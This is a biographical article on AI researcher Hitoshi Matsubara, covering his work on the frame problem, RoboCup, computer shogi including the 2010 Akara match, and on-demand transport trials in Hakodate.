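# Hitoshi Matsubara: A Professional Biography

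## Who is Hitoshi Matsubara, and how did he become an AI researcher?

Hitoshi Matsubara (松原仁, born in Tokyo in 1959) is a Japanese researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his work concerns games, especially shogi, the Japanese form of chess in which players can put the pieces they capture back on the board as their own. He also launched a project to have a computer write fiction, and he has been president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). He worked at a government laboratory for 14 years, then was a professor in Hakodate for 20 years and in Tokyo for four, before moving to Kyoto Tachibana University in 2024.

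The dates of his degrees and main posts come from *令和5年度退職教員の紹介*, the University of Tokyo's notice on staff retiring in the 2023 academic year. Most of the other details come from the profiles accompanying two of his public lectures, *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the world?"; Matsubara, 2018) and *人間の概念を変える人工知能* ("AI that changes the concept of the human"; Matsubara, 2025).

| Date | Degree, post, office or honor |
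|---|---|
| March 1981 | Bachelor's degree in information science, University of Tokyo |
| March 1986 | Doctor of Engineering, University of Tokyo |
| April 1986 | Researcher, Electrotechnical Laboratory (ETL) |
| April 2000 | Professor, Future University Hakodate |
| 2016 | Vice-chair of the board, Future University Hakodate |
| 2016 | President of JSAI (in office when a magazine interviewed him that year) |
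| June 2017 | JSAI Contribution Award for 2016 |
| April 2020 | Professor, University of Tokyo |
| March 2024 | Retirement from the University of Tokyo |
| 2024 | Professor of information engineering, Kyoto Tachibana University |
| By July 2025 | Past president of the Society for Tourism Informatics and past vice-president of the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) |

He still held the Kyoto post in July 2025, when Japan's Ministry of Finance published the second lecture. JSAI reserves the award for people who have done a great deal for the society's administration and growth. It also gave silver Field Innovation Awards to Mirai Share, a company he headed, for 2019, and to TEZUKA2020, a manga project he took part in, for 2020.

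### An unfashionable subject

Matsubara traces his choice of career to kindergarten. Matsubara (2017), in *Making Artificial Intelligence with Feeling*, describes watching *Tetsuwan Atom* (Astro Boy), a television cartoon about a robot boy, and admiring Dr. Tenma, the robot's inventor. His father told him that Dr. Tenma was an engineer, and from then on he told people he would be one too. In junior high school, a musician he liked led him to read Sigmund Freud, which left him with a lasting sense of how little anyone understood about the mind. At university he combined the two interests and planned to build a robot with both intelligence and feelings. Such a robot would need a brain, which led him to AI.

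AI has alternated between booms, when hopes and funding run high, and winters, when both fall. Matsubara entered the field in the middle of the winter that followed the first boom, which took place in the United States and Europe in the 1950s and 1960s. In his 2025 lecture, he blames that boom's collapse on researchers overestimating their computers, which were far weaker than a modern phone, and underestimating people. Anyone can recognize a plastic bottle, but nobody can explain how they do it, so nobody could write the explanation into a program. He dates the start of the winter to the mid-1960s in his 2018 lecture and to the 1970s in the 2017 interview. Japan had not had a first boom, and researchers there had mostly heard that the field had no future.

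Matsubara entered the Faculty of Science at the University of Tokyo in 1977 and said he wanted to study AI. One professor called the subject "rubbish". Matsubara says the professor was not unusual, and that the hostility made AI more attractive to him. He calls himself an *amanojaku*, someone who opposes the majority on principle.

For graduate school, Matsubara applied to an engineering professor famous for work on robots, whom he does not name, because the professor listed artificial intelligence among his research themes. After accepting him, the professor explained that he knew nothing about AI and had listed it because he came across it while doing research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and thought it sounded interesting. He told Matsubara he was welcome to pursue it on his own. Matsubara says he is still grateful for the permission.

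That, he says, made him the first graduate student majoring in AI at the University of Tokyo. He may have been the first to make AI his official field, but other students there were already studying it informally. They came from several professors' laboratories and met on Saturday afternoons in a university classroom for what they called an independent seminar. It had begun with five people and had about twelve when he joined. The university taught no courses on AI and there were hardly any books on it in Japanese, so the members ordered expensive ones from abroad and worked through articles in English.

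The main product of the second AI boom was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists to do part of their job, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a patient's data. In a 2016 interview with the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT, Matsubara ties this boom to the Fifth Generation computer project, which Japan's trade ministry launched in the 1980s. This boom was Japan's first, and the seminar, which anyone could join, grew to 100 people.

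He received his doctorate on 29 March 1986. His thesis, *知能ロボットにおける知識の表現と利用に関する研究* (Matsubara, 1986), deals with how intelligent robots can represent and use knowledge. JSAI was founded the same year, and he joined its editorial staff around that time.

The second boom ended in the early 1990s. Expert systems did well on average but occasionally made mistakes no human would make. Matsubara gives the example of a program that was supposed to choose a treatment for a patient with a fever and recommended letting the patient die. He says that funding for AI research in Japan then fell to "zero", which is surely a figure of speech. Industry had not yet given up on the technology. JIPDEC's *人工知能の技術と市場の動向に関する調査研究報告書* (1992), a survey by a Japanese computing foundation, reported that 7.5% of business establishments had adopted expert systems and that these users rated them highly. The third boom,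 which rests on deep learning (neural networks with many layers that learn from large amounts of data), did not reach the wider public until the 2010s. Matsubara therefore worked through a second AI winter after training during an earlier one, and both shaped what he chose to work on.

### Robot vision at the Electrotechnical Laboratory

In April 1986 he joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory (電総研, ETL), the trade ministry's national laboratory for electronics and computing, and he stayed until 2000. Some English texts call his employer the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), which later absorbed ETL. The English version of *From the Winter Age of AI, to the Frontier*, an interview on the careers site acaric, has him joining "Dentsu", an advertising company. This is a machine mistranslation of 電総研.

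In the same interview he describes his official research as image recognition for robots, which was partly a cover for his work on shogi. The first program he wrote played shogi, but his professor had told him the topic was too difficult to support, so he worked on it secretly at home. He did not publish his first paper on computer shogi until three or four years after he joined ETL, once he had sounded out the people around him.

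Robot vision was a respectable subject, and it fitted the thesis. But besides recognizing objects, a robot has to decide which of the things it knows matter to what it is about to do. Apart from shogi, this was the subject Matsubara published on most persistently in his early years at ETL.

### The frame problem

The standard illustration comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot plans to pull the wagon out of the room, and it does so before the bomb goes off. The robot knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but it failed to work out that moving the wagon would move the bomb.

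The designers make the next robot deduce the consequences of its plan before acting. As the philosopher Ryo Haneji (羽地) retells the story in *「フレーム問題」の解消* ("Dissolving the frame problem"), this second robot proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the color of the walls, starts proving that the wheels will turn, and is still busy when the bomb explodes. So the designers teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones and ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it explains that it is busy finding thousands of irrelevant consequences and adding each to a list of things to ignore, and then it blows up too.

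The frame problem is the difficulty of making a machine consider only what is relevant to an action, without first checking everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* distinguishes a narrow version from a wide one. The narrow problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969, belongs to formal logic. A logical description of an action has to state both what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged, because ordinary logic does not imply that the walls keep their color when a wagon moves. With 10 possible actions and 100 facts, there are 1,000 pairs, and most of them need a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged. The wide problem, which interests philosophers, is how anyone can act on what is relevant without considering everything else.

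Logicians tried to solve the narrow problem with non-monotonic logic, in which a reasoner may assume something by default and take it back later. A robot can then assume that a light stays on unless it learns otherwise, so nobody has to list every action that doesn't affect the light. The best-known puzzle for this approach is the Yale Shooting Problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. Some of these logics allow the conclusion that the gun unloaded itself during the wait and the victim survived. Matsubara and Yamamoto (1989), in *Some Considerations on the Relationship among the Frame Problem, Non-monotonic Logic*, argued that solving this puzzle has no direct bearing on the frame problem. They also denied that the puzzle shows that formal logic is an inferior way to represent knowledge.

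Matsubara's own objection to non-monotonic logic was more basic. Haneji summarizes it from a 1990 essay published in a book alongside work by McCarthy and Hayes. If the robot assumes by default that the light is on, it has to search what it knows for anything that contradicts the assumption before relying on it. If the assumption later turns out to be false, the robot also has to find and withdraw every conclusion it drew from it. The default shortens the description but lengthens the processing. Since reducing one can increase the other, Matsubara thought it pointless to measure only one, and he proposed a "generalized frame problem" of keeping both the amount of description and the amount of processing manageable. He argued that the difficulty arises because any agent can consult only a small part of the information that might bear on what it does.

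Stated this way, the problem no longer depends on computers or logic and applies to anything with limited capacity, including people. Matsubara drew that conclusion with Koiti Hasida (橋田浩一, spelled Hashida in some journals). Matsubara and Hasida (1989) make three main claims in *Partiality of Information and Unsolvability of the Frame Problem*: that humans cannot solve the frame problem either, that it is a mistake to split it into a problem of description and a problem of processing, and that the human failure to solve it is not a defect, because people's flexibility comes from being unable to solve it and sometimes making mistakes.

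The battery story makes the apparent paradox in the last claim fairly easy to understand. A robot that insists on ruling out every irrelevant fact never enters the room. To get the battery out in time, an agent has to leave nearly everything unchecked, so it will sometimes overlook a bomb. An agent guaranteed to avoid the first robot's mistake would be paralyzed like the third. People take the risk of overlooking something, and they usually come to no harm.

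Morioka (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy*, quotes Matsubara as saying in 1990 that researchers should ask "why humans look to be free from the frame problem". Matsubara had set out the problem at length that year in *What is the Frame Problem?* (Matsubara, 1990). His next papers with Hashida aimed at something short of a solution. *Causality as heuristics for a quasi-solution of the frame problem* (Matsubara and Hashida, 1993) uses cause and effect as a rule of thumb. *An Essay on the Design Principle of Intelligence* (Hashida and Matsubara, 1994), a long essay, connects the frame problem with the design of intelligent systems in general.

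Haneji accepts that the frame problem is real for AI as most researchers practised it, but he rejects its extension to humans, who he thinks do not face it at all. He traces the disagreement to an assumption he says Matsubara openly accepts, that thinking comes before acting and consists of manipulating symbols that stand for the world. Anyone who holds this view has to ask how the mind picks the right symbols out of an enormous store. Haneji thinks the view is wrong, at least for living creatures.

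Haneji's main evidence is a classic experiment on kittens raised in the dark. The experimenters gave pairs of kittens three hours of visual experience a day for ten days. One kitten in each pair could walk around, while the other rode in a gondola that reproduced its partner's movements exactly, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, all the walkers but none of the riders put out their paws when lowered towards a table, avoided an apparent drop, and blinked at an approaching hand. Haneji concludes that seeing is a kind of acting, and that the body sorts the relevant from the irrelevant before a reasoning mind has anything to search through.

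The kitten experiment is a good argument against treating perception as passive copying, but a weaker one against Matsubara and Hasida. Showing that kittens need to move in order to learn to see does not establish that a creature with a body never misses something important, and people plainly do. Haneji also admits that he cannot fully explain how the body separates what is important from what is not. Matsubara and Hasida had anticipated this kind of objection in a 1990 article, where they argued that even robots without internal representations suffer from the frame problem. Haneji mentions the article in a footnote and says that answering it would take another paper.

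The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus offers them some unexpected support. He was a lifelong critic of symbolic AI and agreed with Haneji that human skill does not depend on representations. Yet he found that Rodney Brooks's robots, which steer by their sensors and keep no inner model of the world, had not escaped the frame problem. As Morioka reports, Dreyfus complained that the robots react only to fixed features of their surroundings and cannot tell when the context has changed. He thought that besides doing without symbols, a machine would need something very like a human body, with human needs and a cultural background.

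The two sides disagree partly over what it means to "have" the problem. For Matsubara and Hasida, an agent has it if it cannot guarantee that it has considered everything relevant, and by that standard humans have it. Haneji considers whether the problem troubles the agent in practice, and it mostly doesn't trouble humans. On the engineering question, the two sides are closer than they appear. Hideyuki Nakashima, an AI researcher who also taught at Hakodate, is nearer to Haneji on why early attempts failed. In *複雑系情報処理としてのAI研究とその方法論* (中島, 2019), he attributes the failure to the effort to handle everything through internal representations. But he also describes human common sense as the ability to reach suitable answers from incomplete knowledge, with occasional errors, which is close to what Matsubara and Hasida had written thirty years earlier.

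Matsubara remained interested in the frame problem. The University of Tokyo page for his laboratory, from his last years there, lists how to solve it as one of the laboratory's basic themes.

### RoboCup

Soccer poses much the same difficulty for a robot, in a form that spectators can follow. The ball and the other players keep moving, and a robot that tries to consider everything will lose the ball. RoboCup, the international robot soccer contest, began in 1997. The computer scientist Hiroaki Kitano usually gets credit as its founder, and he presented the idea that year with Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, Itsuki Noda and Eiichi Osawa. Matsubara, then at ETL, was one of the organizers, and in the acaric interview he counts this work among his main activities of the period.

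Matsubara worked on shogi and soccer largely because of the AI winters. In the 2017 interview, he says that programming is inconspicuous work that outsiders find mystifying, and that funding will dry up again if the public cannot see what AI researchers are doing. He therefore wanted anyone to be able to understand at least part of his research. A sharp-tongued colleague remarked that Matsubara had said he was going to build Astro Boy but seemed to spend all his time on board games and soccer. Matsubara answered that building Astro Boy requires studying many of the complicated things that people do.

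RoboCup's stated goal is a team of autonomous humanoid robots that can beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. By 2026, more than half the time to that deadline had passed. That year's contest, in Incheon, South Korea, attracted 364 teams from 45 countries and regions, according to Tsinghua University (2026), whose team won the division for large humanoids. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026) reports that teams using robots from the Beijing company Booster Robotics won all three humanoid soccer titles.

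The bigger step came on 5 July 2026, when two teams, HTWK and B-Human, played what the organizers call the first full game of eleven humanoids against eleven on a real, full-sized field (RoboCup, *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon*, 2026). The first humanoid competition, in Fukuoka in 2002, had consisted of very limited challenges, with no proper game. Both teams in the 2026 match were robots, though, so it didn't show how they would fare against good human players. Many of the robots are also still small. Those the University of Texas took to Incheon are less than four feet tall (UT Austin, 2026).

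## What did he contribute to computer shogi and research on games?

Matsubara began writing a shogi program in 1977, as soon as he had a computer to use at university and while he was still teaching himself to program. He wrote it in Fortran, a language designed for scientific calculation, and it never worked properly. In a 2023 column for the IPSJ's magazine, Matsubara says that after moving up to the information science department, he finished a program that solved *tsume-shogi*. These are puzzles in which the attacker must give check with every move until the king is mated. That rule leaves few moves to consider, so the puzzles suit a computer much better than a whole game does.

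Others worked on computer shogi before Matsubara. Takenobu Takizawa of Waseda University and his group started work on a full shogi program in November 1974, and Takizawa dates the first mate solvers to the late 1960s. Matsubara attributes his persistence with games to his family. He learned mahjong in kindergarten, Japanese flower cards early in elementary school and shogi a few years later, and his younger brother runs a video game company.

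He was past 30 when he made his shogi research public because, he says, the atmosphere in Japan until then made games unthinkable as a research topic. When he tried to buy shogi books with research money at ETL, reputedly the freest laboratory in Japan, someone from the office telephoned, interrogated him and made him write a statement of his reasons. In the acaric interview, he says the researchers he consulted had no objection to a shogi paper, but the office staff told him shogi was "just a hobby".

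Once the work was done openly, Matsubara almost immediately began promoting the field. He writes that he has therefore published hardly any papers on shogi, and that other people later published some ideas he had already had. This is a little too modest, since a 2001 project report lists seven papers and talks with his name on them, though only one is his alone. He also wrote *将棋とコンピュータ* ("Shogi and computers", 1994) and edited six volumes on the progress of computer shogi between 1996 and 2012. But he didn't write any of the programs that later beat professionals.

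### Did prejudice against games hold back Japanese AI?

In the same column, he also claims that Japanese AI started late and fell behind because so many computing researchers thought games were an improper subject. Abroad, the founders of the field had treated chess as an obvious test case. In slides for a 2015 lecture, Matsubara says that Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing, Claude Shannon, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Ken Thompson all worked on chess, and that Marvin Minsky was about the only major figure who didn't. Hardly any of their Japanese counterparts studied games, which made it difficult for younger people to do so.

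Matsubara also says that when Japan hosted an international computing conference, the Japanese organizers refused to hold the usual contest between chess programs because they thought it would damage the reputation of the field. The foreign participants wondered whether Japan was repudiating Turing. Matsubara heard this afterwards from others, so it is weaker evidence than the telephone call about the books.

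His other writings don't fully support the claim. In his account of the 2010 match described below, Matsubara says that computer shogi began a quarter of a century after computer chess mainly because shogi is harder, and gives the exclusion of games research as a second important reason. In his 2025 lecture to the Ministry of Finance, he says that Japan spent more on AI than any other country during the 1980s boom, and that the effort failed because computers were too weak, an explanation that doesn't involve prejudice against games.

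Matsubara is probably right that prejudice against games delayed games research in Japan. The difficulty of shogi can't be the whole explanation, since Japanese researchers could have worked on chess like everyone else. The taboo wasn't absolute, though, as programs from Osaka University and Tamagawa University played each other in 1979, in a game that took two months. His argument that the prejudice also delayed AI as a whole is much weaker. One of his professors had called AI itself rubbish, which suggests that the contempt for games was part of a wider contempt for AI rather than the cause of it.

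Attitudes changed in the 1990s because, according to Matsubara, the researchers who disliked games began to retire. In 1999 the IPSJ set up a special interest group on game informatics, which uses games both to build strong programs and to study how people think. The group gave researchers a regular place to present such work. In the acaric interview, Matsubara says he founded game informatics for younger people because he wanted to see more research on shogi and go.

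### Why shogi is harder than chess

Shogi programs generally work like chess programs. They look ahead through possible moves and replies, then score the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning. Both steps are harder in shogi. A player can drop a captured piece on almost any empty square, so there are more moves to search. Games also last longer. Shogi has many weak pieces, which makes the evaluation function harder to write.

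Matsubara gives these figures for the number of ways a game can go from the first move to the last, together with how good computers were in May 2015:

| Game | Possible games | Strength of computers in May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^40 | Ahead of humans |
| Othello | 10^60 | Ahead of humans |
| Chess | 10^120 | Ahead of humans |
| Shogi | 10^220 | Professional level |
| Go | 10^360 | Amateur fifth dan |

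The shogi figure comes from a rough calculation. If a player has about 80 legal moves on an average turn and a game lasts about 115 turns, there are 80^115 possible games, or about 10^219. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn, and games are usually shorter.

Early chess programs imitated people by considering only a few promising moves, but they often threw out the best one. In the 1970s programmers switched to searching every legal move, and the programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Shogi programs didn't reach first dan, the first rank of strong amateurs, until the mid-1990s, but then they gained about one dan every two years. Matsubara, an amateur fifth dan, did better against the programs than most players of his rank because he knew how they worked, but by about 2005 he was losing to them most of the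 time.

The next big advance came from Kunihito Hoki, a chemist who came across the literature on computer chess in the summer of 2004 and decided to write a shogi program that searched every legal move. In a lecture on the program, Bonanza, Hoki describes how he adapted what he knew from controlling chemical reactions so that Bonanza could learn its evaluation function. Bonanza won the world computer shogi championship in 2006. The following March it lost a surprisingly close game to Akira Watanabe, one of the best professionals.

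### How experts choose a move

A professional shogi player looks at a position and sees two or three moves worth considering. Matsubara wanted to know how, partly because computers had nothing like this ability. He got government funding to study professionals' intuition. The study was to have two equal parts: experiments on how the players think, and a computer model based on the results.

Matsubara and his colleagues used an eye camera to record where on the board players looked. They also used protocol analysis, in which players say what they are thinking while they choose a move and researchers study the transcript. They added interviews, analysis of game records and memory tests. In his final report, Matsubara calls these the world's first cognitive psychology experiments on shogi.

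The memory tests repeated famous experiments on chess. Adriaan de Groot, and later William Chase and Herbert Simon, showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Strong players did far better than weak ones when the position came from a real game, but lost most of their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The usual explanation is that experts remember familiar groups of pieces, called "chunks", while beginners have to remember each piece separately. Matsubara found similar results for shogi.

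The experiments on choosing the next move suggested that professionals also remember a sequence of moves as one chunk when each move follows necessarily from the last. Matsubara called these temporal or causal chunks, to distinguish them from the spatial chunks of the earlier chess research. He concluded that a professional's intuition consists of matching the position on the board against a store of both kinds. He admitted that this sounds obvious, but said that nobody had collected evidence for it before.

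Matsubara assumed that chess masters also use causal chunks, but that chess researchers hadn't found them because chess, without drops, is simple enough for spatial chunks to account for the results. This is a guess, as he ran no chess experiments for comparison. The report also doesn't give the number of players or any scores, so it is hard to judge from the report alone how strong the evidence for causal chunks was.

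He scaled back the computer model, partly because the experiments took far longer than he had expected and partly because he had been advised to make the research more distinctive. He built a program that stored the moves a professional had thought of in particular positions and recalled them when the same positions came up again. He was very dissatisfied with it because, as he pointed out, it only retraced what the player had already done, and it could not suggest moves in unfamiliar positions. The program's supervisor judged the work more favorably, crediting him with successfully modeling the process.

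Matsubara's main collaborators were Reijer Grimbergen, a computer shogi researcher, and Takeshi Ito. The University of Electro-Communications (電気通信大学) in Tokyo lists Ito's field as AI and cognitive science, studied through games. In 2006 Ito and Matsubara published *先を読む頭脳* ("The mind that reads ahead") with Yoshiharu Habu, who had held all seven major shogi titles at once in 1996. Habu describes how he thinks and learns, and the two researchers interpret what he says. They were putting the question from the 2001 study to the game's best-known expert, in a book the public could read. However, a champion's description of his own thinking is weaker evidence than an experiment.

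At the end of the study, Matsubara still hoped to build a program that would beat professionals by thinking like a person. The programs that eventually beat them relied on massive search, but he doesn't seem to have minded. In his account of the 2010 match, he repeats an old comparison from AI research, that airplanes fly as well as birds without flying in the same way.

### Akara 2010

In 2007 Matsubara was on the board of the IPSJ, which was looking for a way to celebrate its fiftieth anniversary in 2010. The idea for the match came up after one board meeting, when he went out for drinks with Hideyuki Nakashima, the society's vice-president and the president of Matsubara's university, and the society's secretary-general. They decided that, with enough computing power, a shogi program might beat a top professional by the anniversary. The board approved the project in early 2008, with Nakashima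 as chair of the committee and Matsubara as vice-chair.

Matsubara already knew people at the Japan Shogi Association, the professionals' organization, and sounded them out. The plan was to play a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn and a top player, ideally Habu, in 2010. Then the expected sponsor withdrew, and the 2008 financial crisis deterred other potential sponsors. Negotiations dragged on until the two sides agreed to play in autumn 2010 even without a sponsor. In April 2010 the society's leaders, in academic gowns, delivered a formal written challenge to the association. The opponent was Ichiyo Shimizu, who held the women's Osho title.

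The society named its system Akara 2010, after a Buddhist term for 10^224, which is close to the number of possible shogi games. It combined four existing programs, all former world champions: Gekisashi, GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS. They ran on powerful personal computers and a cluster of more than 100 machines, and chose each move by voting. Gekisashi, the reigning champion, had three points and the others had two each, so two moves could never tie for first place. If all four disagreed, Gekisashi's move won, and if they split into pairs, Gekisashi's pair won five to four.

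The programs voted after about two minutes. If they agreed, Akara played the move. If not, they kept searching and voted again. If they still disagreed after about eight minutes, Akara played the move with the most points. Many of the developers doubted that a committee would play better than its members, but experiments during the project convinced them.

Matsubara headed development on the computer side, but other people did most of the technical work. The four programs had their own authors, and Ito, Hoki and their colleagues wrote the research papers on voting. Matsubara also wanted to avoid a complaint about the Deep Blue match, in which IBM had studied Kasparov's games but told him nothing about its machine. So he and his colleagues explained to Shimizu how Akara worked and gave her the four programs to practice against. He told journalists that Akara had a 95% chance of winning, but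 privately he thought it was about 75%. He and Nakashima were going to shave their heads if Akara lost.

They played at the University of Tokyo on 11 October 2010. Each side had three hours, then one minute per move. More than 750 people came to the commentary. The developers had analyzed Shimizu's games and picked an opening that led to sharp fighting, because programs were relatively weak at slow maneuvering. Matsubara would have preferred the computer to choose the opening, but the technology was not capable of that.

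*清水女流王将 vs あから2010* (鶴岡, 金子 and colleagues, 2011), written by the four programs' developers, explains the voting move by move. On move 36, Akara's turn, Gekisashi voted to retreat a bishop, which the professional commentators also thought natural. Bonanza voted to sacrifice the bishop and attack at once. GPS Shogi and YSS voted to take a pawn with a knight, although Shimizu could immediately capture the knight. Their four points beat Gekisashi's three, so Akara took the pawn. Soon afterwards Shimizu thought for 53 minutes, which left her with less than 40 for the rest of the game. The long wait also caused Gekisashi and GPS Shogi to run out of memory while trying to predict her move.

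The last turning point came at move 66. Three programs chose to drop a bishop on one square, and Gekisashi chose another, deeper in Shimizu's territory. Gekisashi's move trailed by six points to three and was still behind after four minutes. Just before the extended time ran out, Bonanza switched to Gekisashi's move, which won by five points to four. 鶴岡 and colleagues say that a human would find the move very hard to play, and it surprised Shimizu. After her reply, most of the programs rated Akara ahead by more than 1,000 points, on a scale where a pawn is worth about 100. She resigned after move 86, having used all of her three hours. Akara had used 2 hours and 41 minutes.

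Professionals thought the game had been even, or slightly in Shimizu's favor, until the ending. The programs had rated Akara as winning nearly all the way through, but they unanimously chose only 14 of the 36 moves it made from move 16 onwards.

Matsubara had expected the many complaints that it was unfair to use over 100 computers against one woman, but not the complaint that it was unfair to use four programs and that Shimizu should have had three other people to consult. To a programmer, software is always made of several parts, but the public had treated each program as a person. Norio Shiratori, the society's president, described the match in *新たな50年へ向けて* (白鳥, 2011) as a way to interest children in computing at a time when young people were turning away from science and engineering. He hoped for a challenge to the Meijin, the holder of shogi's most prestigious title, in as little as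 three years.

### The end of the project

The society never got that match. Other organizers took over, mainly through the Denosen, a series of public contests between professionals and programs. In 2013 the programs won three games, lost one and drew one, the first time they had beaten active male professionals. The IPSJ's magazine reported that GPS Shogi ran on about 700 computers when it beat Hiroyuki Miura, one of the top-ranked players, that April.

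In 2015 the professionals beat the programs three games to two, but Matsubara regarded the rules as a handicap in the professionals' favor. Each program had to run on a single personal computer. Its author had to lend it to the opponent months ahead and couldn't change it afterwards. One professional won by steering the game towards a bug that the program's author knew about but wasn't allowed to fix.

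In November 2015 Matsubara, by then chair of the committee, declared the project over. Its aim had been to beat a top professional, and he acknowledged that no such game had taken place since the project started. He relied on a statistical analysis which found that programs had caught up with the best players, meaning they would probably win most games in a long series. After the 2010 match he had predicted that this would happen by 2015 at the latest.

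He declared victory in a slightly odd way, but he turned out to be right. The reigning Meijin lost to a program in April 2017 and again in May. In a lecture the following year, the professional Kazuki Kimura said the time limit of five hours per player had been long enough for a human to play at full strength.

Matsubara suggested three new aims for research on shogi: programs that can give a player of any strength a close game, programs that teach well, and programs that learn from games between computers instead of human ones. By November 2023 he was president of the Computer Shogi Association, which runs the world championship. Takizawa was still chair in February 2015, according to the announcement *The 25th World Computer Shogi Championships*, posted by Grimbergen (2015), so Matsubara took over when the contest between programs and professionals was already nearly settled. His more recent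 research on games includes curling and the party game Werewolf.

### From hostility to training partners

In October 2005 the Japan Shogi Association banned professionals from playing computers without its permission. Matsubara thinks they had realized that the games were becoming close. In his 2025 lecture he describes considerable friction from the late 2000s to the mid-2010s, when professionals and fans worried that losing to a machine would damage players' dignity and that the profession might not survive. He says the friction disappeared once the programs were clearly stronger, and that every professional now trains with AI.

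He illustrates the change with a title game between Sota Fujii and Takuya Nagase. Both had prepared with AI, and the first 75 moves followed a known line that AI had more or less shown to be winning for Fujii. Nagase therefore left it with a move he had studied and hoped Fujii hadn't. A few moves later he threatened to capture one of Fujii's silvers with check. Most players would have moved the silver, but Fujii ignored the threat, dropped a lance to attack, and won. Matsubara says AI can choose moves like this but people are usually too frightened to. He also says today's professionals are stronger than those of ten years ago because they study with AI.

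The change was probably more gradual than the lecture makes it sound. In 2013, in the middle of the period of friction, the champion copied a new move from the program Ponanza in a Meijin title game. By the time Matsubara closed the IPSJ project two years later, he had heard that professionals routinely used programs to analyze their games.

Habu largely confirms Matsubara's account of the present, but is more worried about it. In April 2026 Habu wrote that almost all professionals use AI in some way, and that even experienced players have become more likely to make mistakes when an opponent's unexpected move takes them out of their prepared lines. He compares this to being dropped by helicopter partway up a mountain and told to climb from there, whereas players used to get that far on foot and so knew where they were. He also thinks that people who question what the AI tells them can learn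 in half a year what used to take five years.

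## What did he work on in Hakodate, Tokyo and Kyoto?

Hakodate is a port city on Hokkaido whose main industry is tourism. In the acaric interview, Matsubara says that a public university has a duty to contribute to its local community. In Hakodate that meant analyzing tourism, though in other rural areas it might have meant applying AI to fishing or farming. He also thought AI could help local people deal with foreign visitors in other languages. This led him to tourism informatics, which applies computing to travel.

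He chose Hokkaido because he liked it and had often traveled there as a student. Getting around the island is inconvenient, so he also worked on transport. He admits that many projects he spent a lot of time on in these years came to nothing, but the transport project led to a working system and a company.

### On-demand transport

In *IT が可能にする新しい社会サービスのデザイン* ("Designing new social services that IT makes possible"), the final report of a project that ran from 2012 to 2015, Nakashima describes a vicious circle in regional cities. People buy cars, so buses lose passengers and run less often, which drives away more passengers. Meanwhile, more old people are giving up their driving licenses and need the buses. The researchers' solution, the Smart Access Vehicle System (SAVS), was to replace every bus and taxi in a city with shared vehicles that have no fixed routes or timetables and are all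 directed by one computer system.

Nakashima led the project. A group at AIST under Itsuki Noda, whom Matsubara knew from RoboCup, worked on the method for assigning passengers to vehicles, and a group in Nagoya modeled demand. Matsubara worked on the road trials.

A passenger marks a pick-up point and a destination on a phone, and can add a latest arrival time. The system then does the following:

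1. For each vehicle, it takes the list of stops the vehicle is due to make and tries inserting the new pick-up and drop-off at every possible place in the list.
2. For each arrangement, it adds up the delays to the stops already on the list, then adds the time until the new passenger would arrive. The total is the cost.
3. The vehicle's cheapest arrangement becomes its bid. If every arrangement would make somebody miss a deadline, the vehicle doesn't bid.
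4. The vehicle with the lowest bid gets the passenger.

Suppose there is a straight road marked in minutes of driving. Vehicle A is at 0, with a passenger, Aya, who is going to 6. Vehicle B is empty and at 10. Ken is at 4 and wants to go to 9. Ignoring the time spent at stops, the costs are:

| Vehicle and route | Delay to Aya | Ken arrives after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pick up Ken, drop Ken, drop Aya | 6 min | 9 min | 15 |
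| A: pick up Ken, drop Aya, drop Ken | 0 min | 9 min | 9 |
| A: drop Aya, go back for Ken, drop Ken | 0 min | 13 min | 13 |
| B: pick up Ken, drop Ken | 0 min | 11 min | 11 |

A bids 9 and B bids 11, so Ken shares vehicle A with Aya. If Aya were going 6 minutes in the opposite direction, A's best bid would be 21 and Ken would get vehicle B. The method doesn't always find the best overall plan, because the system never moves a passenger to another vehicle when later requests come in. The system also turns down requests when walking would be faster.

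The researchers tried the system on the streets of Hakodate three times:

| Trial | Vehicles | People requesting rides | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013, six days | 5 | 38 | 1,020 |
| April 2014, one day | 16 | 34 | 58 |
| May–June 2015, four days | 20 on one of the days | 211 | 523 |

Elsewhere in the report, Nakashima says the 2015 trial had 30 vehicles and 400 users. The larger number of users may include people who traveled with the person who made the request.

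As far as the researchers knew, the 2013 trial was the first time anywhere that a computer had dispatched several shared vehicles in real time with no human operator. In 2015 the riders were people attending JSAI's annual conference, who filled in questionnaires after 217 of the rides. About 70% of the answers were "very satisfied", and nearly all the rest were "satisfied". Among car owners, 29% said they would want to give up their cars if such a service were available at home and cost less than owning a car. But the riders were visitors to an AI conference and rode for free, so their answers are a poor guide to what the people of Hakodate would do.

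The trials tested only whether the system worked, so the researchers used simulations to assess its efficiency. At 5,000 requests an hour, roughly the existing demand for buses and taxis, 700 three-passenger vehicles were enough to keep the average wait to about two minutes. Including the wait, journeys took about five minutes longer than by private car. Hakodate had about 1,000 buses and taxis, so the plan looked feasible, although the simulated vehicles all drove at a constant speed.

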